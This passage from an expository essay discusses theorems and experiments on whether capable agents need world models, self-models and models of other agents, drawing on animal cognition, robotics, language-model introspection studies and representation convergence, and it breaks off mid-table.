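The bolted door also suggests that the missing condition is a variety of tasks. Its regulator has only one job, for which a fixed habit can be enough, but an agent that has to do many different things in the same place can't rely on one habit.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a theorem about agents of this more flexible kind. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the current state and takes an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. These probabilities never change, the agent has at least two actions, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The transition probability *p* is the probability of moving from one particular state to another after a particular action.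 A full table of transition probabilities is enough to simulate the environment, so Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation to that table with limited error.

The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states, or take a particular action there, now, at the next step or eventually. An agent may have to achieve several such subgoals in order, and the depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in the sequence. A robot that has to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger has a goal of depth 3. If a goal allows alternatives, such as cleaning the two rooms in either order, its depth is that of the deepest alternative.

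The theorem assumes that the agent is competent. On every goal of depth *n* or less, an agent with failure rate δ must have at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's probability of success. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. This requirement is called a regret bound because it limits how far the agent falls short of the best. The theorem places no conditions on how the agent works or how it learned, except that it must always act the same way in the same circumstances.

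Given such an agent, one can calculate an estimate *p̂* of every transition probability from its choices alone. For any *n* greater than 1, the error satisfies

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[ 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable and as its goals become deeper. Even an agent with δ close to 1, which may fail most of the time, must contain an accurate model if it meets its regret bound on deep enough goals. When δ is small and *n* is large, the error falls faster than the formula suggests, as the sum of a term proportional to δ/√*n* and one proportional to 1/*n*.

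Rare events are an exception. For an event with a probability of 0.001, a perfect agent at depth 201 has an error bound of about 0.003, three times the probability itself. The theorem therefore allows such an agent to treat the event as impossible.

### How choices reveal a probability

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the probabilities. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.3, and we want to recover this number by watching an agent. We give the agent a goal that lets it step left or right before pulling the lever 100 times. It succeeds if it stepped left and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it stepped right and the door opens more than *k* times.

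The agent's first step shows which alternative it has chosen. After that, skill can't improve its chances. It can always get back to the lever for the next trial, it has no time limit, and each pull has the same 30% chance. The best achievable chance of exactly *r* openings is therefore the ordinary binomial probability,

[100! / (*r*!(100 − *r*)!)] × 0.3ʳ × 0.7¹⁰⁰⁻ʳ,

and adding these up gives the chance of success for each alternative.

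| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | A perfect agent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16% | 84% | Right |
| 29 | 46% | 54% | Right |
| 30 | 55% | 45% | Left |
| 35 | 88% | 12% | Left |

We now repeat the offer with *k* rising from 0 to 100. A perfect agent steps right every time until *k* reaches 30, then switches to the left. Dividing 30 by the 100 trials gives 0.3, the probability we were looking for. Each trial uses two subgoals, one for returning to the lever and pulling it, and one for the result. Adding the first step gives a depth of 201, and at that depth the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.046.

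An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may succeed only half as often as the best agent, so it can choose the worse alternative only when that alternative has at least half the better one's chance of success. It still has to step right for *k* up to 27 and left from 32 upwards. Its first switch must therefore come somewhere from 28 to 32, which gives a surprisingly accurate estimate of between 0.28 and 0.32.

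Agents that pursue only immediate goals do not need a world model. To open a door in the next step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If a lever works 30% of the time and a button 20%, the agent should pull the lever, just as it should if the figures were 90% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind needs no world model, because its choices put no limits on the transition probabilities.

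The same difficulty affects shallow goals to a lesser degree. A depth of 3 allows one trial, and in this test a single trial shows only whether the door is more likely to open than to stay shut. The ravens' goal of taking a stone, carrying it to a box and opening the box also has only a few steps, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether they had a model of what they were doing.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the recipe on simulated agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. The recipe still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error as long as the agent did well on average, and the error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem would predict. So the result doesn't seem to depend on the agent being competent at every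 goal, at least in a very small environment.

### Agents that act at random or see only part of the world

The original theorem allows for chance in the environment, but it requires a deterministic agent that sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements.

An agent that can act randomly could avoid learning by tossing a coin at every offer to decide whether to step left or right. Its chance of success would be the average of the chances for the two options, which is always at least half the chance for the better one. An agent allowed a failure rate of 0.5 could therefore pass every test without containing any information about the lever, so Cifuentes's proof requires δ to be below 0.5. Allowing randomness also loosens the guarantee. For a perfect agent with 100 trials and a probability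 of 0.3, the error bound is about 0.069 instead of 0.046.

The result for partly observed environments holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. With no time limit, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the lever and pull it as many times as the goal requires, without needing to recognise where it is. It only has to make the right choice at the start, which requires knowing the odds. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has.

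The theorem depends on goals being stated in terms of the real state of the world. If goals instead concern what the agent observes, and every state looks the same to it, the agent can be optimal without any information about the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also be false if agents are rewarded for speed. Natural selection fits the first condition because it rewards real outcomes, and a rabbit that fails to notice a fox still gets eaten. But animals have limited time, so the theorem might not apply to them.

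Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Instead of a bet on a count over many trials, we can offer the agent a choice between one opening of the door and a run of failures. One opening has a probability of 0.3. Four failures in a row have a probability of 0.7⁴, or 0.24, so a perfect agent prefers the opening. Three failures in a row have a probability of 0.343, so it prefers the failures. From these two choices alone, we can infer that the probability of an opening is between about 0.276 and 0.318, and the deeper goal has a depth of only 9. This makes the theorem easier to apply to real agents, whose goals seldom resemble a bet on the count over a hundred trials.

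### What the agents would have in common

Suppose two agents in the same environment are both perfect at goals of depth 201. Each agent's model contains the lever's probability to within 0.046, so the two models can't differ by more than 0.092. This holds even if one agent is an animal and the other a machine, provided both meet the conditions. This is convergence in the strictest sense, and it is in the information that the agents' representations carry.

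The theorem leaves the form of the representation open. It is about the agent's policy, the complete set of rules for what the agent does given each goal and history. A huge table with the right action for every case would qualify. Anyone could use the recipe above to extract the lever's probability of 0.3 from the table, though no entry would contain that number and nothing in the table would calculate with it. Richens and colleagues state that they have proved that the policy contains the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Two agents could therefore satisfy the theorem with very different mechanisms.

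In practice no agent could use such a table. By Cifuentes's count, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A real brain or network must generate its choices from something far more compact, and a set of transition probabilities is an obvious candidate. This argument makes an explicit model plausible, but it isn't part of the proof. Experiments on separately trained networks are needed to test whether compact models also use matching codes.

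The theorem also takes the states and actions as given, and real agents differ in both. A bat that hunts moths in the dark has to predict echoes but can ignore colour. A program that trades shares doesn't need to know the weight of a cup. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) argues that different models may represent different parts of the world, at different levels of detail, depending on what is useful. Agents with different senses, bodies or tasks could therefore all satisfy the theorem and still have little information in common. The overlap should grow as agents become more general, because they have to deal with more of the same world.

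What an agent must learn about its environment also depends on the kind of generality. The theorem covers many goals in one environment, whereas general intelligence, as defined here, also requires success in many environments. Richens and colleagues compare their result with an earlier one by Richens and Tom Everitt, which showed that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. For example, if a barometer's needle and the weather always change together, an agent can plan well without information about which one drives the other. It needs that information once somebody starts moving the needle by hand. Generally intelligent agents would therefore need to have more in common than the 2025 theorem requires.

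Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem might also explain how animals came to have world models. An animal that has to succeed at a range of tasks on the first attempt, because failure could kill it, would need a model even without the special pressures that some biologists credit, such as a complicated social life. This would be a good reason to expect convergence across lineages if animals face enough deep goals. Nobody has shown that they do, and a lineage with a few reliable habits may survive very well, as bacteria do.

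The theorem describes agents that can pursue whatever goal they are given, so it gives no reason to expect them to want one thing rather than another. An agent that wants the door open and one that wants it shut can use the same information about the lever.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler worked out in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, and he could predict their positions without knowing why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits makes the same step from Kepler to Newton.

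They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. It was extremely accurate on new solar systems, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, which should be easy for a system that already has Newton's law in some form. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces as examples, and its remaining answers were poor.

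They also trained it to give the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

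Networks trained on the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. The moves they ranked highest were legal at least about 90% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues trained such networks further to reconstruct the board, the networks often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal moves right. They had recovered only as much of the board as the task required.

The orbit network isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because it doesn't meet the conditions. It has no goals and no actions that could affect a planet. It was trained to predict the next position, which is closer to the immediate goals that the theorem exempts than to a long sequence of subgoals. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only information about what happens next, and the network has plenty of that. By the definition used here, the network has a good world model of undisturbed orbits. It lacks the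 short law that explains them, but the theorem doesn't require one.

The experiment is much better evidence against a stronger claim, that accurate prediction forces every system towards the theories people hold. Kepler's work is also evidence against that claim. A system that steered a spacecraft would be a fairer test, because each engine burn would take the craft to places and speeds for which planetary orbits are a poor guide. The system would need the information in Newton's law in some form, though not necessarily as a formula.

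*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to details of the training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random initial code, so at first the network treated neighbouring positions as no more alike than positions on opposite sides of the Sun. Training only partly corrected this. A linear fit from the trained codes to positions had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that can't recover distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

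Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks continuous coordinates, and added noise to the training examples so that small errors would not build up. The networks then learned coherent models, but which model depended on how many past positions they were given. With a long record, a network fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler would have done. With only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces. Over a short enough interval, a planet's last two positions and the force acting on it determine its next position, so a network with a short memory has to rely on something like the force.

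These orbits were simpler than those in the original experiment, with one planet and the same strength of gravity every time. Even so, the same kind of network can predict the same orbits using two different internal models, and here the length of its memory determined which one it learned.

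## Must a capable agent also model itself and other agents?

The networks that predicted orbits had no effect on the planets, whereas an animal changes much of what it senses by moving. When you turn your eyes ten degrees to the right, the image of the room slides ten degrees to the left, just as it would if the room had rotated around you. An animal that could not tell these cases apart would be frightened whenever it looked around.

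In 1950 the physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that nervous systems solve this problem by subtraction. Along with each command to the muscles, the brain produces a copy of the command and uses it to predict what the senses will register. Whatever remains after subtracting the prediction must have come from outside:

external change = sensed change − predicted effect of one's own movement.

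In the example, both terms on the right are ten degrees, so the remainder is zero and the room seems still. Pressing on the edge of an eyelid also moves the eye, but without the usual command, so there is no prediction to subtract and the room appears to jump. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt turned a drone fly's head upside down and fixed it there. Whenever the fly turned, the image moved opposite to the predicted direction, so the subtraction doubled the signal instead of cancelling it, and the fly went round in circles.

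Crickets have the same problem with sound. In 2006 James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig identified a single neuron that damps a cricket's hearing in time with its own chirps, so the cricket can still hear other sounds between them. Prediction is also one reason people find it hard to tickle themselves. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues had volunteers stroke their own palms through a robot, and the stroke felt more ticklish when the robot delayed it by a fraction of a second.

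A self-model is internal information about an agent's own body, state, abilities or behaviour, so even the cricket has a minimal one. The theorem about world models suggests that other capable agents need at least this much, because its probabilities describe what follows an agent's own actions, and those results depend on the agent's body. A plank that holds a cat will break under a horse, so a cat and a horse that both plan well must have different expectations about crossing it. But the theorem does not require either animal to store this information separately or label it as being about itself.

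### A robot that worked out its own shape

The robot that Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described in *Science* in 2006 did store its model of itself separately. It had four legs, eight motorised joints, and sensors for tilt and the angle of each joint. Its program described the parts but not how they fitted together.

The robot began by making an arbitrary movement and recording how its body tilted. The program then produced 15 candidate models of the body that fitted the record as well as possible, and searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, since its result would be the most informative. After 16 rounds, the program used the best model to simulate ways of walking, and the robot used the most successful one on the real floor.

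The researchers then removed part of a leg. The sensor readings no longer matched the predictions, so the robot went back to testing candidates, revised its model of the damaged leg and developed a new gait to compensate.

This shows that a self-model can be useful, but it is weak evidence that a capable agent would develop one by itself, because the engineers had built in the modelling procedure. Robots can also recover from damage in other ways. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a library of about 13,000 gaits. When damaged, the robot tried promising gaits until it found one that worked, usually in less than two minutes, without ever identifying which leg was broken. The library came from a simulation of the undamaged body, so this robot also relied on information about itself, but it used that information quite differently from the earlier robot.

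### Fish in front of mirrors

In the best-known test of self-recognition in animals, in 1970, Gordon Gallup put dye on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees. When they woke, they used a mirror to find and touch the marks. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces* also lists dolphins, Asian elephants, magpies and house crows as able to recognise themselves in mirrors. Most monkeys fail the usual test. If these reports are right, mirror self-recognition has probably evolved several times.

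The most disputed candidate is the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off the skin of larger fish. The 2019 report on the first experiment, *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, explains that this diet makes the wrasse a good subject, because it already notices odd spots on skin and has reason to react to them. It bites parasites by instinct, so a fish acting on instinct alone would bite the mirror. A fish has no hands, so the experimenters marked its throat and counted how often it scraped its throat on the bottom of the tank.

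The primatologist Frans de Waal wrote in his commentary on the experiment, *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, that it takes a generous interpretation to see this behaviour as self-inspection guided by a mirror. He was also unsure whether the fish were looking at themselves.

Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, answered some of the criticism. All 14 fish in a new group scraped their throats after receiving a brown mark, but only when they had a mirror. Blue and green marks didn't cause scraping, and neither did seeing another fish with a brown mark. A sceptic can say that a test which works only with parasite-coloured marks measures a response to parasites. Kohda and colleagues can reply that a fish has no reason to remove a mark that doesn't look harmful, and that a simple response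 to parasites should also have appeared when the mark was on another fish.

A fish might still pass the mark test by noticing that the image moves whenever it does, which needs little more than the subtraction that crickets and flies perform. Photographs are a better test because they don't move. *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (2023) used both tests, and all ten fish passed the mark test. Before they had seen a mirror, the fish attacked photographs of both themselves and strangers. Afterwards they were much less aggressive towards their own photograph, and their reaction to composite pictures depended on whose face was in them. The fish had apparently stored something about how their own faces look.

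Very distantly related vertebrates would then have converged on an ability, and perhaps on a representation. This is not evidence that a wrasse thinks about its past or its character, as people do. A failed test is even harder to interpret, since the animal may have poor eyesight or not care about marks.

### Can a language model detect changes inside itself?

Researchers can alter a language model's internal activity and ask whether it notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first released in 2025, describes such a test on the company's Claude models. To isolate the pattern of activity for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activity after a request to talk about that word and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern in some trials, and asked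 whether it detected anything.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly. Otherwise, a model that had already written about bread, for example, could have inferred from its own text that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard models claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

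In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply, as though the model had written it, and asked whether the word was intentional. Opus 4.1 normally answered that it was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the pattern for that word into the model's earlier activity, the model answered that the word was intentional. The model was therefore using a trace of its earlier activity to distinguish its own outputs from inserted ones, somewhat as a brain uses the copy of a motor command to distinguish its own eye movements from movement in the world.

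*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. One model, Qwen, reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but lack reliable access to what it is.

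The altered models also answered yes to some absurd questions. At one setting, Qwen did so 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than either, so some of the effect remained, but a good part of any raw "yes" rate may be noise.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise the more basic objection that in Lindsey's design, "someone has altered my activity" and "something is odd here" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a topic, but its internal activity was unchanged. Two models that had seemed to detect injections frequently labelled these trials as injections too. When the models could choose between a change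 to the text, a change to their activity and no change, they still could not reliably tell the first two apart. Singh and colleagues add that a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeds a threshold would also be accurate, but would not be monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

Later experiments keep the text fixed and ask the model where the change occurred, which it couldn't tell from a general sense that something is odd. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered the activity of three smaller models at one of ten positions, or at none, and asked the models which it was. The models picked the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, where guessing among the positions would give 10%. On unaltered trials, they correctly answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time. Changes of the same size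 in random directions didn't produce the effect. One small group of components influenced whether a model reported a change, and one or two others helped to select the position.

Even this may require less self-knowledge than it seems to. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OLMo 3, whose developers have published copies from every stage of training, could find the altered sentence among nine. The final version, before any training as an assistant, succeeded 89.6% of the time at the most favourable setting. A simple statistical classifier that read the model's activity scored 99.1%. The classifier had already reached 98.3% early in training, when the model itself was still guessing, and it scored 37% on an untrained network with random weights. An alteration evidently leaves an obvious trace further along in the network, and training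 adds the ability to report it.

Telling whether an injection has occurred seems to require a further stage of training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained only on text claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Models began to distinguish the two cases after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training can also suppress reports of injections. When Macar and colleagues removed one model's tendency to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7%.

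Other experiments test whether models can describe their own behavior. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices that never mentioned risk by name. The models then described themselves with words such as "bold", while models trained on cautious choices described themselves as cautious. Models trained to write insecure code likewise rated their code as less secure. The training examples contained no description of these habits for the models to repeat. But Lederman and Mahowald cite later work in which a single direction in a model's activity captured this kind of self-description, so the mechanism may be quite simple.

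In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. The models did this better than other models trained on the same record of their behaviour, which suggests that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks. By contrast, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

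LLMs therefore contain some information about themselves, and a little of it appears in their self-reports. These reports depend heavily on the question asked, where the model was altered and how it was trained. None of these experiments shows that LLMs use the same mechanisms as people, who also often invent explanations for their actions.

### Ravens, apes and the social intelligence hypothesis

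Other agents are usually the hardest part of an environment to predict, because they learn and may be trying to mislead. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that primates became intelligent mainly to deal with one another, an idea Alison Jolly had suggested ten years earlier after watching lemurs. Under this social intelligence hypothesis, whenever one animal gets better at outwitting its companions, life becomes harder for the rest, so selection keeps favouring more intelligence.

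Robin Dunbar supported the hypothesis by showing that primates in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. But when Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017, diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Finding ripe fruit is also difficult, and social life may be only one of several pressures toward larger brains.

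If social life does select for a theory of mind, the ability to predict others by representing what they see, want or believe, ravens are good animals to test for it. They steal each other's hidden food, and they hide it more hurriedly when a rival is watching. Critics pointed out that a raven might just be reacting to the sight of the rival's head. In 2016 Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner therefore tested ten ravens with no rival present. The ravens first learned to look through a peephole into the next room. Later each raven hid food while a loudspeaker next door played raven sounds. The ravens behaved as though a rival could see them when the peephole was open, and as though they were alone when it was closed.

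The ravens seem to have used their own experience of the peephole to work out what another raven could see. They could not have been following another bird's gaze, because no other bird was there. A more specific rule, such as "hurry when there are noises and an open hole", could still explain the result, though it is hard to see how the ravens would have learned it.

Knowing what another agent sees is simpler than knowing what it believes. Also in 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed apes a film in which a man in an ape costume hid in one of two haystacks while a person watched. After the person went away, the man moved to the other haystack and then left altogether. The researchers tracked the apes' eyes as the person came back to look for him. Of 30 apes that looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at the one where the person wrongly believed the man to be.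 In a second film, with a stone hidden under a box, 17 of 22 looked first where the person wrongly believed the stone to be. If the apes had looked at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten for the first film and one in sixty for the second.

Krupenye and colleagues designed the film so that the man was in neither haystack at the end, so the apes weren't simply looking towards where he really was. They might still have used a rule such as "people search where they last saw something". Kano and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a barrier that looked opaque. Some apes had learned from experience that they could see through it, while others had learned that they couldn't. All the apes then watched the same film of a person behind such a barrier. Only those that had experienced it as opaque expected the person to search in the wrong place.

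### Mice and artificial agents that interact

*Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Zhang, Phi and colleagues, 2025) compared animals and machines directly. The researchers recorded activity in a region at the front of the brain that helps to regulate social behaviour while pairs of mice met, sniffed and fought. They looked for patterns of activity in one mouse that rose and fell with patterns in the other. These shared patterns accounted for about 30% of the variation in the activity of inhibitory neurons, but only about 5% in excitatory ones. The patterns disappeared when a divider separated the mice. Coordinated movement alone did not explain them, because they also carried information about the partner's behaviour that was unrelated to the mouse's own movements.

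The researchers next trained two artificial agents, each with its own network of 256 units. An explorer was rewarded for visiting new tiles, and a chaser was rewarded for running into the explorer and keeping it in view. As the agents learned to interact, shared patterns of activity appeared in their networks too. Control agents with no reward for interacting developed almost none, even when they could see the whole arena. Removing the ten strongest shared patterns from a chaser's network made it collide with the explorer less often, while removing a similar amount of other activity at random had no significant effect.

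Weizhe Hong, the senior researcher, says in UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* that the results suggest a fundamental principle of how any intelligent system processes social information. That claim goes further than the evidence. The study compared mice with mice and agents with agents, but never checked whether a mouse and an agent encode a partner in the same way. We should also expect some correlation whenever two systems affect each other. For example, two thermostats in adjoining rooms will switch on and off in related patterns because heat leaks through the wall.

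The better evidence is that both kinds of network came to represent the partner, and that the chaser's behaviour depended on those representations. The networks therefore converged in what they represented. But they represented movement, and nothing in the experiment required a mouse or an agent to represent a belief. *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, a follow-up on cooperation, again reports similar strategies and representations in mice and artificial agents.

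### Theory of mind in language models

LLMs do well on written tests of theory of mind. In 2024 Michal Kosinski published results for 40 false-belief tasks, most of them about people who had not seen what was in a container or where something had moved. A model got credit for a task only if it answered all eight versions correctly, including some in which the person's belief was true. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do.

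Critics usually object that LLMs can pass such tests by recognizing familiar wording, since psychologists have published stories of this kind for decades and LLMs have been trained on them. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made small changes to the stories. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and a person who can't see inside will believe the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would expect chocolate.

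Kosinski's true-belief versions partly meet this objection, and newer models have improved greatly since these tests. But a score can also mislead because a model may correctly state what a person knows and then fail to use this in a prediction. In *SimpleToM* (2024), Yuling Gu and colleagues told models about a shopper who picks up a tin of crisps without knowing that they are mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always said correctly that the shopper didn't know, but in stories of this kind it correctly predicted only about half the time whether she would pay for the tin or report it.

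Animals can't have learned from published stories, but the objection to the LLM tests is much like the one to the early raven experiments. Both ravens and LLMs might be responding to a surface cue that usually accompanies a mental state. Researchers can check for this by changing the cue while keeping the mental state the same, or by changing the mental state while keeping the cue. It is a separate problem whether LLMs that pass such tests found their own solution or learned ours from human writing.

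### What a capable agent actually needs

Whether an agent must keep track of what others believe depends on the task. Suppose a rival watches someone put food in box A. The person then moves the food to box B, half the time in the rival's sight and half the time behind its back. The final scene is the same either way, but the rival will go to B if it saw the move and to A if it didn't. A predictor that uses only the final scene can't be right more than half the time, however clever it is. One that also keeps a record of what the rival saw can be right every time.

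Any agent that reliably predicts the rival must therefore carry information that varies with the rival's belief. That information could be anything from a rule about where animals search to a much richer picture of another mind. The argument applies only when there are other agents whose behaviour matters. Zhang's control agents shared an arena with another agent but had no use for a model of it. An agent that is competent in many environments will meet some where it does need such a model, so the case for necessity is stronger for general intelligence than for narrower intelligence.

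Intelligence probably does not have to begin with social life, since octopuses are intelligent but mostly solitary, and a typical octopus never meets its parents. Piero Amodio and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the ancestors of octopuses became intelligent after losing their protective shells, which exposed them to more predators. Predators are agents too, so an octopus may still benefit from predicting what other agents will do.

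Octopuses also give reason not to assume that every self-model resembles ours. So many of their neurons are in the arms that a severed arm keeps grasping things for about an hour. In 2014 Nir Nesher, Guy Levy and colleagues found that severed arms would grip a bare dish or a skinned piece of octopus arm, but not octopus skin. Something in the skin seems to stop the suckers from attaching. An octopus can therefore avoid tangling its arms without its brain tracking the position of all eight. The brain still has some control over the arms, since octopuses can learn to guide one arm through a maze by sight. They distinguish self from other partly in the skin and partly in the brain, a different mechanism from ours for some of the same abilities.

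The boundary between self and other is even less clear for an AI system. One set of weights can run as thousands of copies at once, each with a different conversation in its memory. If one copy deletes a file, another copy has no record of the command, so it can't predict the change and subtract it from what it observes. For this purpose, the two copies are separate agents. But all the copies would respond in much the same way to the same input, so a model's information about its own behaviour also applies to every other copy. An animal usually has a single body, which marks the same boundary both for tracking the effects of its actions and for predicting behaviour.

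The role a model plays may also matter. Macar and colleagues found that their model detected injected thoughts best when it answered as the assistant it had been trained to be, and unreliably when they presented the exchange as a story or as a conversation between two named characters. A self-model might therefore describe the weights, one running copy or the assistant character, which can differ in what they remember and how they behave. Dolgikh (2024), in *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, argues that researchers should judge self-awareness in machines by the functions it serves rather than by its similarity to human self-awareness. This seems right for a system divided so differently from a person.

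A capable agent in a changing world therefore needs some information about itself, and about other agents if it deals with them. Neither requirement implies a human-like self, with one body, a continuous memory and a concern for its own survival.

Whether any of these systems is conscious is a separate question. The subtraction in a fly's brain and the body model in Bongard's robot work whether or not the fly or the robot has subjective experience. Lindsey states that his experiments don't address whether AI systems have such experience. Reports can be a poor guide even to states that researchers know to be present. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), experimenters injected a pattern associated with pain into language models. The pattern changed the models' behaviour and was still detectable at the point where the answer formed, yet the models hardly ever reported it more often than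 in matched control trials. Neither a report nor its absence can settle whether such a pattern involves any feeling.

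## Do separately trained neural networks learn the same representations?

The theorem about world models guarantees that two sufficiently capable agents in the same environment carry much of the same information, but not that they store it in the same way. One might store something like a map and the other something like a list of directions. Neural networks are convenient for studying this because researchers can train many of them separately, on different data and for different tasks, and then read every number inside them.

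When a network processes a picture or a sentence, each layer turns the input into a long list of numbers, called the input's representation at that layer. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Researchers compare two networks by how these points are arranged. If a sparrow is close to a canary and far from a bus in both networks, their representations have something in common, even if the individual numbers differ. Comparing the lists number by number doesn't work, because they may have different lengths and, since training starts from random weights, the fortieth number in one network usually has nothing to do with the fortieth in another.

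### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data, tasks and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. The paper compares photographs and sentences to those shadows, and claims that networks trained on either will learn to model the same world that produced them.

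Some of the evidence comes from earlier experiments that joined parts of different networks. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi connected the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another, with a small trained adapter in between. The combined network still performed well, even when one half had been trained on pictures of objects and the other on pictures of places. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. In 2022 Luca Moschella and colleagues joined networks without a trained adapter. They described each text by its similarity to other texts, which let them connect the first part of a network trained on English to the second part of one trained on French.

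Huh and colleagues added two comparisons of their own. Among 78 image networks, those that did well on more of 19 test tasks had representations more similar to one another's. The researchers then gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to image networks and the pictures' captions to language models trained only on text. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled an image network's arrangement of the pictures.

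The 78 networks amount to far fewer than 78 independent cases, because they come from two basic designs and many of them learned from the same collections of photographs. The comparison between pictures and text is better evidence of convergence because the inputs are so different. Even these inputs are not fully independent, since people took the photographs and wrote the captions.

### Counting shared neighbours

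The main measure in these comparisons is called mutual nearest neighbours. For each item, one finds its *k* nearest neighbours in each network and counts how many are the same. If *A*(*i*) and *B*(*i*) are the two sets of neighbours for item *i*, and there are *n* items, the score is

(1/*n*) × the sum over all items of |*A*(*i*) ∩ *B*(*i*)| / *k*.

It is 1 if every item has the same neighbours in both networks and 0 if no item has any in common.

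Suppose an image network and a language model each place five items along a line. (Real networks use hundreds or thousands of dimensions.) The image network has the sparrow at 0, the canary at 2, the lemon at 3, the taxi at 7 and the bus at 8. The canary may be near the lemon because both are yellow. The language model has the lemon at 0, the canary at 4, the sparrow at 5, the taxi at 11 and the bus at 12. Each item's two nearest neighbours (*k* = 2) are as follows.

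| Item | Nearest two in the image network | Nearest two in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Canary, lemon | Canary, lemon | 2 |
| Canary | Lemon, sparrow | Sparrow, lemon | 2 |
| Lemon | Canary, sparrow | Canary, sparrow | 2 |
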